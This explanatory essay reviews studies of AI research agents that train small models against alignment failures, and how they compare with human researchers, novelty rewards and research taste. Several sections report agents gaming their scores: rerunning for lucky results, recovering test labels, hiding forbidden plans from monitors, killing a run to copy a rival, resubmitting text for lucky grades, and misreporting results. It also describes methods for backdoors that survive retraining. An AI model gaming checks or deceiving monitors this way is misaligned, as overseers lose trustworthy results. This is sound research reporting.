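In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing). For each one, they chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

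Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a description that it could not change after seeing the results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program returned the scores. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or on text written by the agent or any larger model. A method therefore could not succeed just by teaching the small model to imitate a better-behaved one.

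The agents' score was the safety headroom closed. On a benchmark where a perfect result is 1, this is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the score of the model before training. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the headroom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them using a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product.

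Suppose a method closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 1% on the third. The ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is only 20%. If the method brings no improvement on one benchmark, its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to reduce the failure in every setting the benchmarks covered.

When Chen and colleagues gave teams of agents a single benchmark to raise, the teams' best methods carried over poorly to other benchmarks. One team worked on prompt injection. Its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on its own benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Three teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. All three raised their own benchmark, but on the benchmarks they had not seen, the average change from their winning methods was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

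Anthropic reports that, with the full sets of benchmarks, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom. Sycophancy was among the hardest failures. The best method for it closed 67.7% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, and the overall figure of about 26% implies less than 10% on the third.

### Tests outside the agents' score

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark put the model in a new kind of situation where it had to use software tools. For power seeking, it used more games from the same collection as two of the scored benchmarks.

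Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods for each failure, so they needed another test of their choices and used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one model invents a scenario meant to provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods earned better ratings than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation. The gains also persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

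However, methods with higher scores did not always do better in audits. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the agents' ranking. Lower ratings are safer.

| Position in the agents' ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
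| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. On prompt injection, moving from the middle to the top improved the rating by only 0.4, and on deception the top method did no better than one in the middle. The gains in the upper half may have been partly luck or specific to the benchmarks, or the audit may be too coarse to detect them. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell, and Chen and colleagues leave the question open. For deception, the method near the bottom was worse than no training, even though its score was slightly positive.

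In further experiments, the score came from Petri itself. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Both models improved on all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. These results show that agents can raise an audit score on large models, but Petri was no longer an independent check because the agents were trying to raise its score.

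### Losses that the checks allowed

Making a model less useful is an easy way to make it look safer, so Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if it caused a significant drop, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the untrained model's. On a 200-question test with 75% accuracy, each interval extends about 6 points on either side, so a model has to lose about 12 points to fail. Chen and colleagues estimate 11 to 13.

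The winning methods used up much of this allowance. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The method for reducing reward hacking also lost 10 points in mathematics. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the cases were independent and rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The cases are not fully independent, because some share a target model and its baseline measurement, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation.

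Anthropic's summary says the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the same study, more cautiously describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability.

Refusing more requests is another easy way to look safe. In one of the jailbreak experiments, methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed a check for this. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed the check, and the best one that passed reached 21.6. On the larger model, the winner passed the check by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. A search that keeps whatever scores highest tends to end up at the edge of what a check permits, so the check's tolerance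 matters a great deal.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

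The researchers never saw a score, though. Each wrote a plan, and Chen and colleagues implemented it and ran the training with three random seeds. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and saw the result of each one. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A first attempt is likely to score zero because the score is a geometric mean, which is zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

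Anthropic's most striking figures come from deception, where the agents closed 85% of the headroom and human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is the average for six researchers, while the agents' figure is for their best method, averaged over several runs. Anthropic describes that method as 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean the human proposal closed roughly 60% to 70%. At their core, both methods trained the model on its own honest answers, so that it would say the same thing under pressure as without it. The agents' method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in the text was true.

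The agents' advantage is clearer when their costs are compared with those of human researchers. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, so a single untested idea could cost $1,200. Five agents, at roughly $4 an hour each in model usage, cost about $960 for 48 hours, excluding GPU costs. In that time, they proposed and tested about 150 methods.

### How much of a top score is luck?

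Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, like the forty models that differed only in their random seeds, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 3 points, the winner would appear about 8 points better than it was.

A standard error of this size is plausible here. The benchmarks had around 200 test examples on average, which at 50% accuracy gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, or 7% of the remaining headroom. Combining three equally noisy benchmarks would reduce that to about 4%. As with the forty models, part of the error is shared by all the methods, and that part doesn't affect which method scores highest.

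The geometric mean can also magnify the effect of luck. If a method closes 68%, 33% and 8% of the headroom on three benchmarks, its total is 26%. If a lucky run lifts the 8% to 15%, the total rises to 32%. When the result on one benchmark is near zero, a small error in it moves the total by almost as many points as it moves that result.

In practice, some methods really are better than others, which reduces the share of the winner's lead that is due to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case:

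expected overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ

σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.6 for 150. If the methods are equally good, h² is 0 and the formula again gives 8 points. Suppose instead that the standard deviation of their true quality is 6 points and that of the measurement error is still 3. Then h² is 0.8 and σ is 6.7. The winner will measure about 17.5 points above the average method, of which 14 are real and 3.5 are luck. The full formula also has a term for errors that all candidates share, and this term averages zero if the selection uses fresh data.

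An agent that hill-climbs on a noisy score can also keep harmful changes. If a change lowers the true score by one standard error, noise will still make it look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 3 points, accepted changes that lower the true score by 3 points would appear to raise it by about 1.6 points on average.

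The number of attempts can decide which of two equal competitors appears to win. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two systems with the same true performance and reported the best score of each. Three attempts inflated a system's score by 1.5 points, and 50 attempts inflated it by 4.0. The comparison between agents and researchers has the same imbalance. There were about four human ideas per failure, and the best of four equally good ideas is expected to score one standard error too high, compared with 2.6 for the best of 150. With a standard error of 3 points, luck would put the agents ahead by about 5 points. That is too little to explain their lead on deception, but it could matter where the margin was small.

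An idea's score can also depend on luck in how it was coded. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had language models write several programs for each of a set of machine learning ideas, then chose the program with the best development score. On new data, the chosen programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points when the model worked within tight limits and 0.80 when it worked more freely. Newly written programs for the same ideas gained only 0.10 and 0.35. A few datasets account for most of this difference, and on a typical one it was close to zero. Still, someone who reuses a winning program can expect a larger gain than someone who writes new code for the same idea.

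### How the agents gamed their scores

In both studies some agents also raised their scores by means that the researchers had not intended. Wen and colleagues say that none of them had predicted the kinds of gaming they found in the first study:

- Dataset shortcuts: agents used patterns in the data that happened to go with correct labels. In mathematics, for instance, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher altogether.
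- Lucky seeds: agents kept the best-scoring of many random seeds. In the extreme case, they used the winning model to train the next generation and repeated the process.
- Recovered answers: by comparing the scores of repeated submissions, agents worked out the correct labels of some test items.
- Direct checking: on code, agents ran the programs instead of relying on the weak teacher's labels.

Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it caught, but neither account of the study gives the number of attempts. In the second study, Chen and colleagues counted cheating attempts by having one model read the record of each of the 1,601 methods, including the agent's reasoning, and another review the suspicious cases. They confirmed attempts in 39 records, or 2.4%.

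In 26 of the 39 attempts, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data modelled on the format of the tests, and in eight the agent disguised a forbidden plan in the proposal it submitted for approval. Some attempts belonged to more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a method that the study reported.

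The 2.4% includes only the attempts that the monitoring models caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. But Li and colleagues built HackBench, a benchmark for locating reward hacks, and concluded that current research agents cannot locate them well enough.

The same models have cheated far more often elsewhere. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several examples. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. On another programming benchmark, the software company Cursor judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution in 63% of the cases it solved. These figures make 2.4% look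 low, but they do not show that Chen and colleagues missed most of the cheating, because the tasks gave the models different opportunities to cheat and the evaluators counted different things.

Agents other than Claude have the same problem. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents from several developers trained language models to raise the models' scores on benchmarks. All the agents showed that they knew the rule against using test data, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max still gamed a benchmark of how well models call software functions with three of the four models it was training.

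### Which safeguards helped?

In the first study, limiting the number of submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. A limit that strict would also leave an honest agent with almost no feedback. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and gamed the score in the same ways. Wen and colleagues also tried to close the loopholes they discovered, but the agents found new ones.

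A test set with harder or unfamiliar questions did not always help either. Wen and colleagues included one for each task, but in mathematics and code it contained the same shortcuts as the main data, so methods that relied on those shortcuts still scored well. The researchers therefore recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

Asking a model not to cheat is also unreliable. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 test by METR in which a model hacked its task in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the instructions included "Please do not cheat", and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". When METR asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%.

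Chen and colleagues required each agent to submit a trained model, whereas Wen's agents had submitted predictions. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked them from reading the held-out data. Before each training run, one monitoring model checked the code for forbidden data and another checked that the written description matched the code. The evaluator scored only code that the monitors had approved.

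None of the attempts to copy the tests' format or mislead the reviewer reached the top three, and recovering test answers is not among the three kinds of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed. This suggests the restrictions worked, but the study had no comparison group without them. Its agents also ran on a newer model and had a different task from those in the other study, so comparing the two cannot show how much each restriction contributed.

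These barriers were less effective against lucky reruns, the most common kind of cheating and the only one that ever succeeded. A rerun needs no secret data or forbidden code, and an agent that honestly makes small changes to a method also gets another chance at a lucky score each time. Retesting the finalists on new data addresses both cases, because the luck that put a method at the top of the first ranking does not carry over.

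## Does telling agents where to look, or rewarding novelty, give better results?

A score measures how well a method worked but doesn't determine what the agent should try next. People can influence that choice by suggesting a direction or rewarding the agent for finding something new. Rewards for novelty are much older than today's research agents.

### Rewarding curiosity

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) reviews nearly two decades of attempts to build curious machines. Schmidhuber's first design, from 1990, learned to predict its next observation and earned a reward in proportion to its errors. This assumed that a large error meant there was something to learn, which is wrong when the observations are random. An agent facing a screen of white noise can never predict the next image, so it keeps earning high rewards and has no reason to look elsewhere.

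In 1991 he made the reward depend on how much the predictions improved, and he later restated this in terms of compression. Anyone who discovers a regularity in some data can store the data in fewer bits, because they only need to record what the regularity leaves out. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can encode them briefly, and defines their interestingness as the rate at which this beauty increases:

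I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data, O(t) is the observer's state at time t, and B is the beauty. Suppose a record of falling objects takes 10,000 bits. An observer who works out the law of gravity might store it in 2,000 and earn a reward for the 8,000 saved. White noise still takes 10,000 bits however long the observer studies it, and the view in a dark room takes almost none to begin with, so the observer earns no reward for either.

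The measure depends on what the observer can learn. A short program can compute the digits of π, but they look random to a simple statistical learner, so they would count as boring for that learner. The reward also doesn't account for what people value, which was Gangloff's objection to measures that a program learns from its own exploration.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) went further and dropped the goal from the search. It argued that rewarding progress towards a goal can steer a search away from it. In a maze, for example, a robot that earns points for being near the exit may get stuck in a dead end beside it, because the only way out first leads in the other direction. Novelty search ignores the exit and favours whatever behaves differently from earlier attempts. Lehman and Stanley found that it did significantly better than a goal-directed search at navigating mazes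 and at making a two-legged robot walk.

Rewarding novelty may not work as well for research agents as it does for robots in mazes. A maze has a limited number of places to visit, so a robot that keeps going somewhere new has a good chance of reaching the exit. But a research agent can keep producing new variations of a method without ever learning anything useful.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

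*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) also describes how an agent can exploit a novelty measure by producing many solutions that differ only superficially. To address this, it proposes asking a language model what people would find interesting.

The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. An agent had to learn 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe. The researchers added 90 boring tasks, which were numerical repeats such as "collect N wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They compared three ways of choosing which tasks the agent practised. The first chose at random. The second favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate had recently changed, a measure called learning progress that is closely related to Schmidhuber's reward. The third used learning progress too, but also asked GPT-3 which tasks were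 interesting, given what the agent could already do, and cut the weight of the boring ones to a thousandth.

| Method of choosing tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3 | 14 | 82 |

These figures are medians of ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time. With GPT-3's help, the agent even learned more of the boring tasks, although it seldom practised them.

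GPT-3's choices worked almost as well as the researchers' own labels. But the researchers had made the boring tasks by repeating, combining or rewording the interesting ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can recognise near-duplicates, but it provides little evidence about whether one can recognise a promising research idea.

### A vague direction for each agent

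In the April study, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague research direction and left the agents to come up with specific ideas. These agents recovered almost the whole performance gap. Another team of nine agents, which got no directions, improved much more slowly and finished with a lower score.

To see why, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles. At each step, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families the agents were working on:

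H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. H is 0 if all nine agents work on the same family, about 1 bit if five work on one family and four on another, and about 3.2 bits, its maximum, if all nine work on different families. Agents given directions stayed spread out, while those without directions soon crowded into a few families, especially self-training.

However, there was only one team of each kind, and the agents in a team read each other's findings, so they don't count as nine separate trials. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes this point about research proposals, treating them as the product of a group's shared history. The directions may have helped by pointing to good places to look rather than by keeping the agents apart. A team whose nine agents all had the same good direction would have helped to separate these explanations.

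Wen and colleagues also noticed while developing the system that agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. The workflow required them to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a full experiment and then analyse it, which pushed them into full training runs before they had done a quick check of the assumption behind the idea. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance led to much worse results. The ideas leaned heavily towards self-training, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice.

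They also came to prefer letting agents choose their next idea over using evolutionary search, which selects and alters ideas according to their scores. Evolutionary search can keep ideas diverse by giving extra weight to neglected directions, but it uses only the final score, so it may drop a whole approach because of one badly chosen setting. An agent can read the training logs, find the problem and try again.

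All these observations come from development logs. The researchers saw the same patterns in many runs but did not validate them at full scale, and they give no figures.

### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues tested much more specific guidance in the August study. In each of 30 runs, they gave the agents one of the human researchers' ideas to implement faithfully and then improve. After giving the idea a fair trial, the agents could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same seven alignment failures, the agents chose their own starting point. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

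Another experiment on jailbreaks tested whether several human ideas would work better than one. The researchers ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different idea. The teams without human ideas finished highest on average, though the differences were within the margin of error.

The different ideas broadened the search at first. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured the entropy of the mix of families over eleven successive methods at a time. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of ten methods from one family and one from another.

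The main runs also relied heavily on one approach for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer over another. Averaged over the ten failures, the breadth of ideas stayed roughly flat while the scores rose. The runs made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter. Most searches gain fastest at the start, and the agents explored only slightly more broadly in that quarter than later, though Chen and colleagues call it the exploratory phase.

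Restricting the agents to a poor direction hurt their results. In one sycophancy run, they could choose their own data but could only use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Their best method closed 4.5% of the headroom, compared with 26.4% in the unrestricted run, even though they proposed more methods than in any other run. Another run also allowed self-distillation, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself, and the result rose to 18.7%. These are single runs, all on sycophancy, but the gaps are large. A bad restriction can evidently do more damage than a human starting idea that the agents are free to drop.

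### A filter for novelty

The researchers could also reject predictable ideas instead of suggesting new ones. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor to the Crafter work, compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones and has a language model judge whether it is interestingly new. Chen and colleagues built a similar filter for research methods. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge searched the web for related work and rated how surprising a method would be to a researcher who knew the literature, on a scale from 1 to 100. Agents could train a model only if their method scored above 60, but they could resubmit as often as they liked.

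The table compares the winning methods with and without the filter.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Effect of the filter on the agents' score | Better | About the same |
| Effect of the filter on the Petri audit | Worse | Much better |

The rise in novelty is unsurprising, since the filter blocked everything the judge rated 60 or lower. The ratings also came from language models, and agents could resubmit without limit, so they could try different wordings until one scored well. The ratings therefore do not show that specialists would have found the methods original.

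The audits are more informative. For power seeking, the novel method was far safer than the ordinary winner in conversations of every length. For sycophancy, the novel method scored higher on the agents' benchmarks but was barely better than the untrained model in the audit. There was only one filtered run for each failure, so either result could be due to chance. The filter can clearly lead agents to different methods, but there is no sign that novelty keeps them from choosing a method that works only on the benchmarks.

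### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because "direction" meant a vague area to explore in the April study and a complete method that agents had to implement first in the August study. Specific ideas written in advance did not help in either study, whether Claude wrote them (April) or people did (August). Chen and colleagues did not test vague directions in the August study, so they did not try to repeat the April result.

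In August, unlike in April, four additional agents surveyed the literature before each run and wrote a short guide to every relevant method they found. Agents with and without human ideas could read this survey, which may have provided some of the guidance that the directions gave in April. In a test on sycophancy without internet access, agents closed 29.4% of the headroom with a stored survey and 20.7% without one. However, each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues saw larger differences between repeats of the same run. The August agents also ran on a newer model, Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 4.6, and may have needed less help.

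The tasks may be the main reason. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, using the same language model and code editor for all of them. A simple hill-climber had an average improvement of 0.192, almost the same as the 0.193 of the best agent, which was also the most complex. The hill-climber was the best of the six on tasks where small changes often helped. On tasks where few changes helped, it tended to stall, and agents that pursued several lines of research at once did better.

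Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts by hill-climbing and branches out when it stops improving. It averaged 0.208, though they tested it on the same 18 tasks they had drawn the idea from.

This could explain the disagreement if good methods were rarer in the April study than in the August one. The April problem, weak-to-strong supervision, was still open, and the best tuned method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap. For the August failures, many partial remedies had already been published. But nobody measured how often a small change helped in either study, and the human researchers' low scores showed that the August task was not easy either.

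Broader evidence on diversity is also mixed. In 324 runs, Zou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.012) between an agent's final improvement and the variety of its solutions. Runs that moved far from the original code did slightly better (0.115), as did those that concentrated on a few lines of change. But this analysis pools all tasks, and average improvements ranged from about 0.01 on some tasks to about 0.9 on another. Differences that large could hide an effect of diversity within each task. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, which concluded instead that more diverse ideas predict better results on MLE-bench.

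### Diversity or taste?

A common objection to automated research is that models lack research taste, the ability to recognise which problems and experiments are worthwhile. Wen and colleagues reply that if only the final result matters, agents may not need taste, or "just diversity" may be enough. They point out that an elegant idea can do worse than a plain one.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of this ability. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each run gets 40 hours on one GPU and performs one experiment at a time. The researchers compared models with the best of at least two human experts on each of eight machine learning tasks, using a compute multiplier:

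compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

The multiplier is the time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach it, so if the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4 achieved 0.03. Both models used the same code-writing agent, so the difference came from how they chose experiments and what they concluded from the results. When experiments run one at a time, a model cannot make up for poor choices by trying many in parallel.

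That counts against the idea that diversity is enough, at least when computing time is limited. The case against it is weaker if only the final score matters. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months. An agent with plenty of computing time can probably recover from many bad choices. Jaffe and Sherburn did not vary the diversity of ideas, so their results do not show how much diversity would add.

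Good experimental choices also did not require very original ideas. The researchers had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Those from the least efficient runs mostly tuned existing recipes, while those from better runs mostly combined known components. None of these submissions, and none from the human experts, contained a major component new to the literature. This may help explain why the human ideas and the novelty filter made so little difference to the agents' scores in August.

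Unlike the models, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

TasteVal gives models a fixed problem, so it does not test whether they can choose one worth solving. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests judgement by asking models to choose between two options at decision points in long research and engineering tasks. An answer counts only if the model chooses correctly with the options in both orders. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

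Efficient experimentation also seems to depend on having a clear score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human experts could see their scores. Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that might resemble the hidden test data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and its scores on that data were often a poor predictor of its real test results.

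## What do research agents produce when no reliable score exists?

When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four machine learning tasks, the models could still build tests that approximated it. Many research questions have no scoring method to approximate. No program can compute whether an argument is sound or whether an experiment answers its intended question, so researchers rely on people or an LLM judge to grade the work.

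When no reliable score exists, poor research can have three causes. The agent may be unable to do the research, it may have been given the wrong goal, or the judge may reward the wrong work. The remedy depends on the cause, because a stronger model will only pursue a bad goal more efficiently, and a better goal won't help an agent that can't tell a weak experiment from a strong one.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

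In 2026 Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, ran fleets of four to six Claude agents on alignment tasks, usually for about 16 hours. Each fleet submitted a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scored every finding on a held-out metric and posted the score on a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's findings.

In one experiment, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts. A bundle might link the colour red, dogs and triangles, and a model that had learned it should be able to fill in the rest when given some of its parts. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that the experiment had gone well. The researcher had missed three behaviours recorded in the logs, though none of them ruined the experiment. One agent had killed its own run to copy a competitor. Another had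 decided that the public metric was uninformative and worked directly on the held-out one. A third had concluded that the differences between the top scores were mostly noise, and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row because only its best score would count.

In the next run, the agents had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that would survive later training without making the model less capable. The evaluator retrained each submitted model in a fixed way and checked whether the backdoor remained. The agents immediately got the maximum score, which nobody had intended. With no more points to gain, they devised harder attacks of their own, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make backdoors survive random retraining. The researchers judged this by far the most successful run. When they repeated it with one fewer agent, the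 agents again reached the maximum score and built stronger attacks.

Arcadia's explanation is that the agents could no longer pursue the letter of the task and so were free to pursue its spirit. This is plausible, but the agents could still measure their success. Anyone can attack a model and see whether the backdoor survives, so the agents could write their own tests, and they had nothing to gain by gaming those tests.

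The agents in the last run had no such test. They had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety were spreading to the researchers who talk to it. LLM judges graded the post. After about 150 submissions, little had changed except the wording and the order of the sentences. The agents had discovered that the same text could score 5.75 on one reading and 3.0 on another, so they stopped looking for evidence and kept resubmitting the text, hoping for a lucky grade.

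The researchers tried to stop this during the run. When they asked the agents to try new things, the agents made slightly larger changes to their phrasing. When they changed the weights in the score, the agents worked out that half of it now came from a simulated debate. The agents then ran practice debates on models of their own and decided that those results were noisy too. The researchers also supplied a version of the post that a human researcher had been writing, but the agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly, and went back to resubmitting. A longer repeat with a different Claude model and no interventions had much the same result.

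The researchers had fixed the post's conclusion in advance, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged the behaviour. Agents told to argue for one position whatever they find may infer that misrepresenting results is acceptable. The instruction also made evidence less useful to the agents, because it could not change the conclusion and they could only improve the grade.

### Asking the agents what they are doing

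A couple of hundred findings are hard to read, and the agents' descriptions of their work became less intelligible as the runs went on. Arcadia's researchers therefore used check-ins, in which they copied an agent's conversation in the middle of a run and questioned the copy, which left the run undisturbed. They asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. Another model then rated the answers and the agent's behaviour on a scale from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the outcome the researchers wanted).

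Low ratings led the researchers to discover the misconduct in the concept run. The agent that submitted near-duplicates said openly that it was hoping one would get a lucky score, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. The check-ins also revealed good work that the researchers had missed. In the repeat of the essay run, one agent restarted with a fresh context and began collecting data from an online forum for alignment research instead of resubmitting rivals' texts.

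The method's obvious weakness is that an agent can lie, as Arcadia's researchers point out. The question about competition is also leading, so an agent that blames the leaderboard may just be agreeing with the questioner. And the rating comes from another LLM judge. An agent's submissions are better evidence than what it says about itself, and ten near-identical entries in a row are suspicious whatever the agent says in the check-in.

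### Two unpublished research questions

The essay run combined a loaded question with an erratic judge, whereas Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used neutral questions and expert judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question of each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. Researchers who had written those papers then graded the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

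One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was prepared for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and paid GPU time.

The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". The traits it studied looked hand-picked, and one of its measures might have been circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Both reviewers found the writing almost impossible to follow. Both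 papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have been enough to get them rejected unread.

The agents could handle the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they tested them on small, synthetic or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and spent the remaining days documenting the failure. Both agents used less than half of their model budgets.

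The agents also failed to use good advice. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools.

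Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them. Subordinate agents misreported results in five cases, but the main agent caught all five.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. Still, the AI reviewer never accepted either paper, so the poor grades are unlikely to be mainly prejudice. The task may have contributed to them, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. When the researchers repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it also ran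 underpowered experiments and made no new contribution, although it did find real-world data to work with.

### Reinventing a training method

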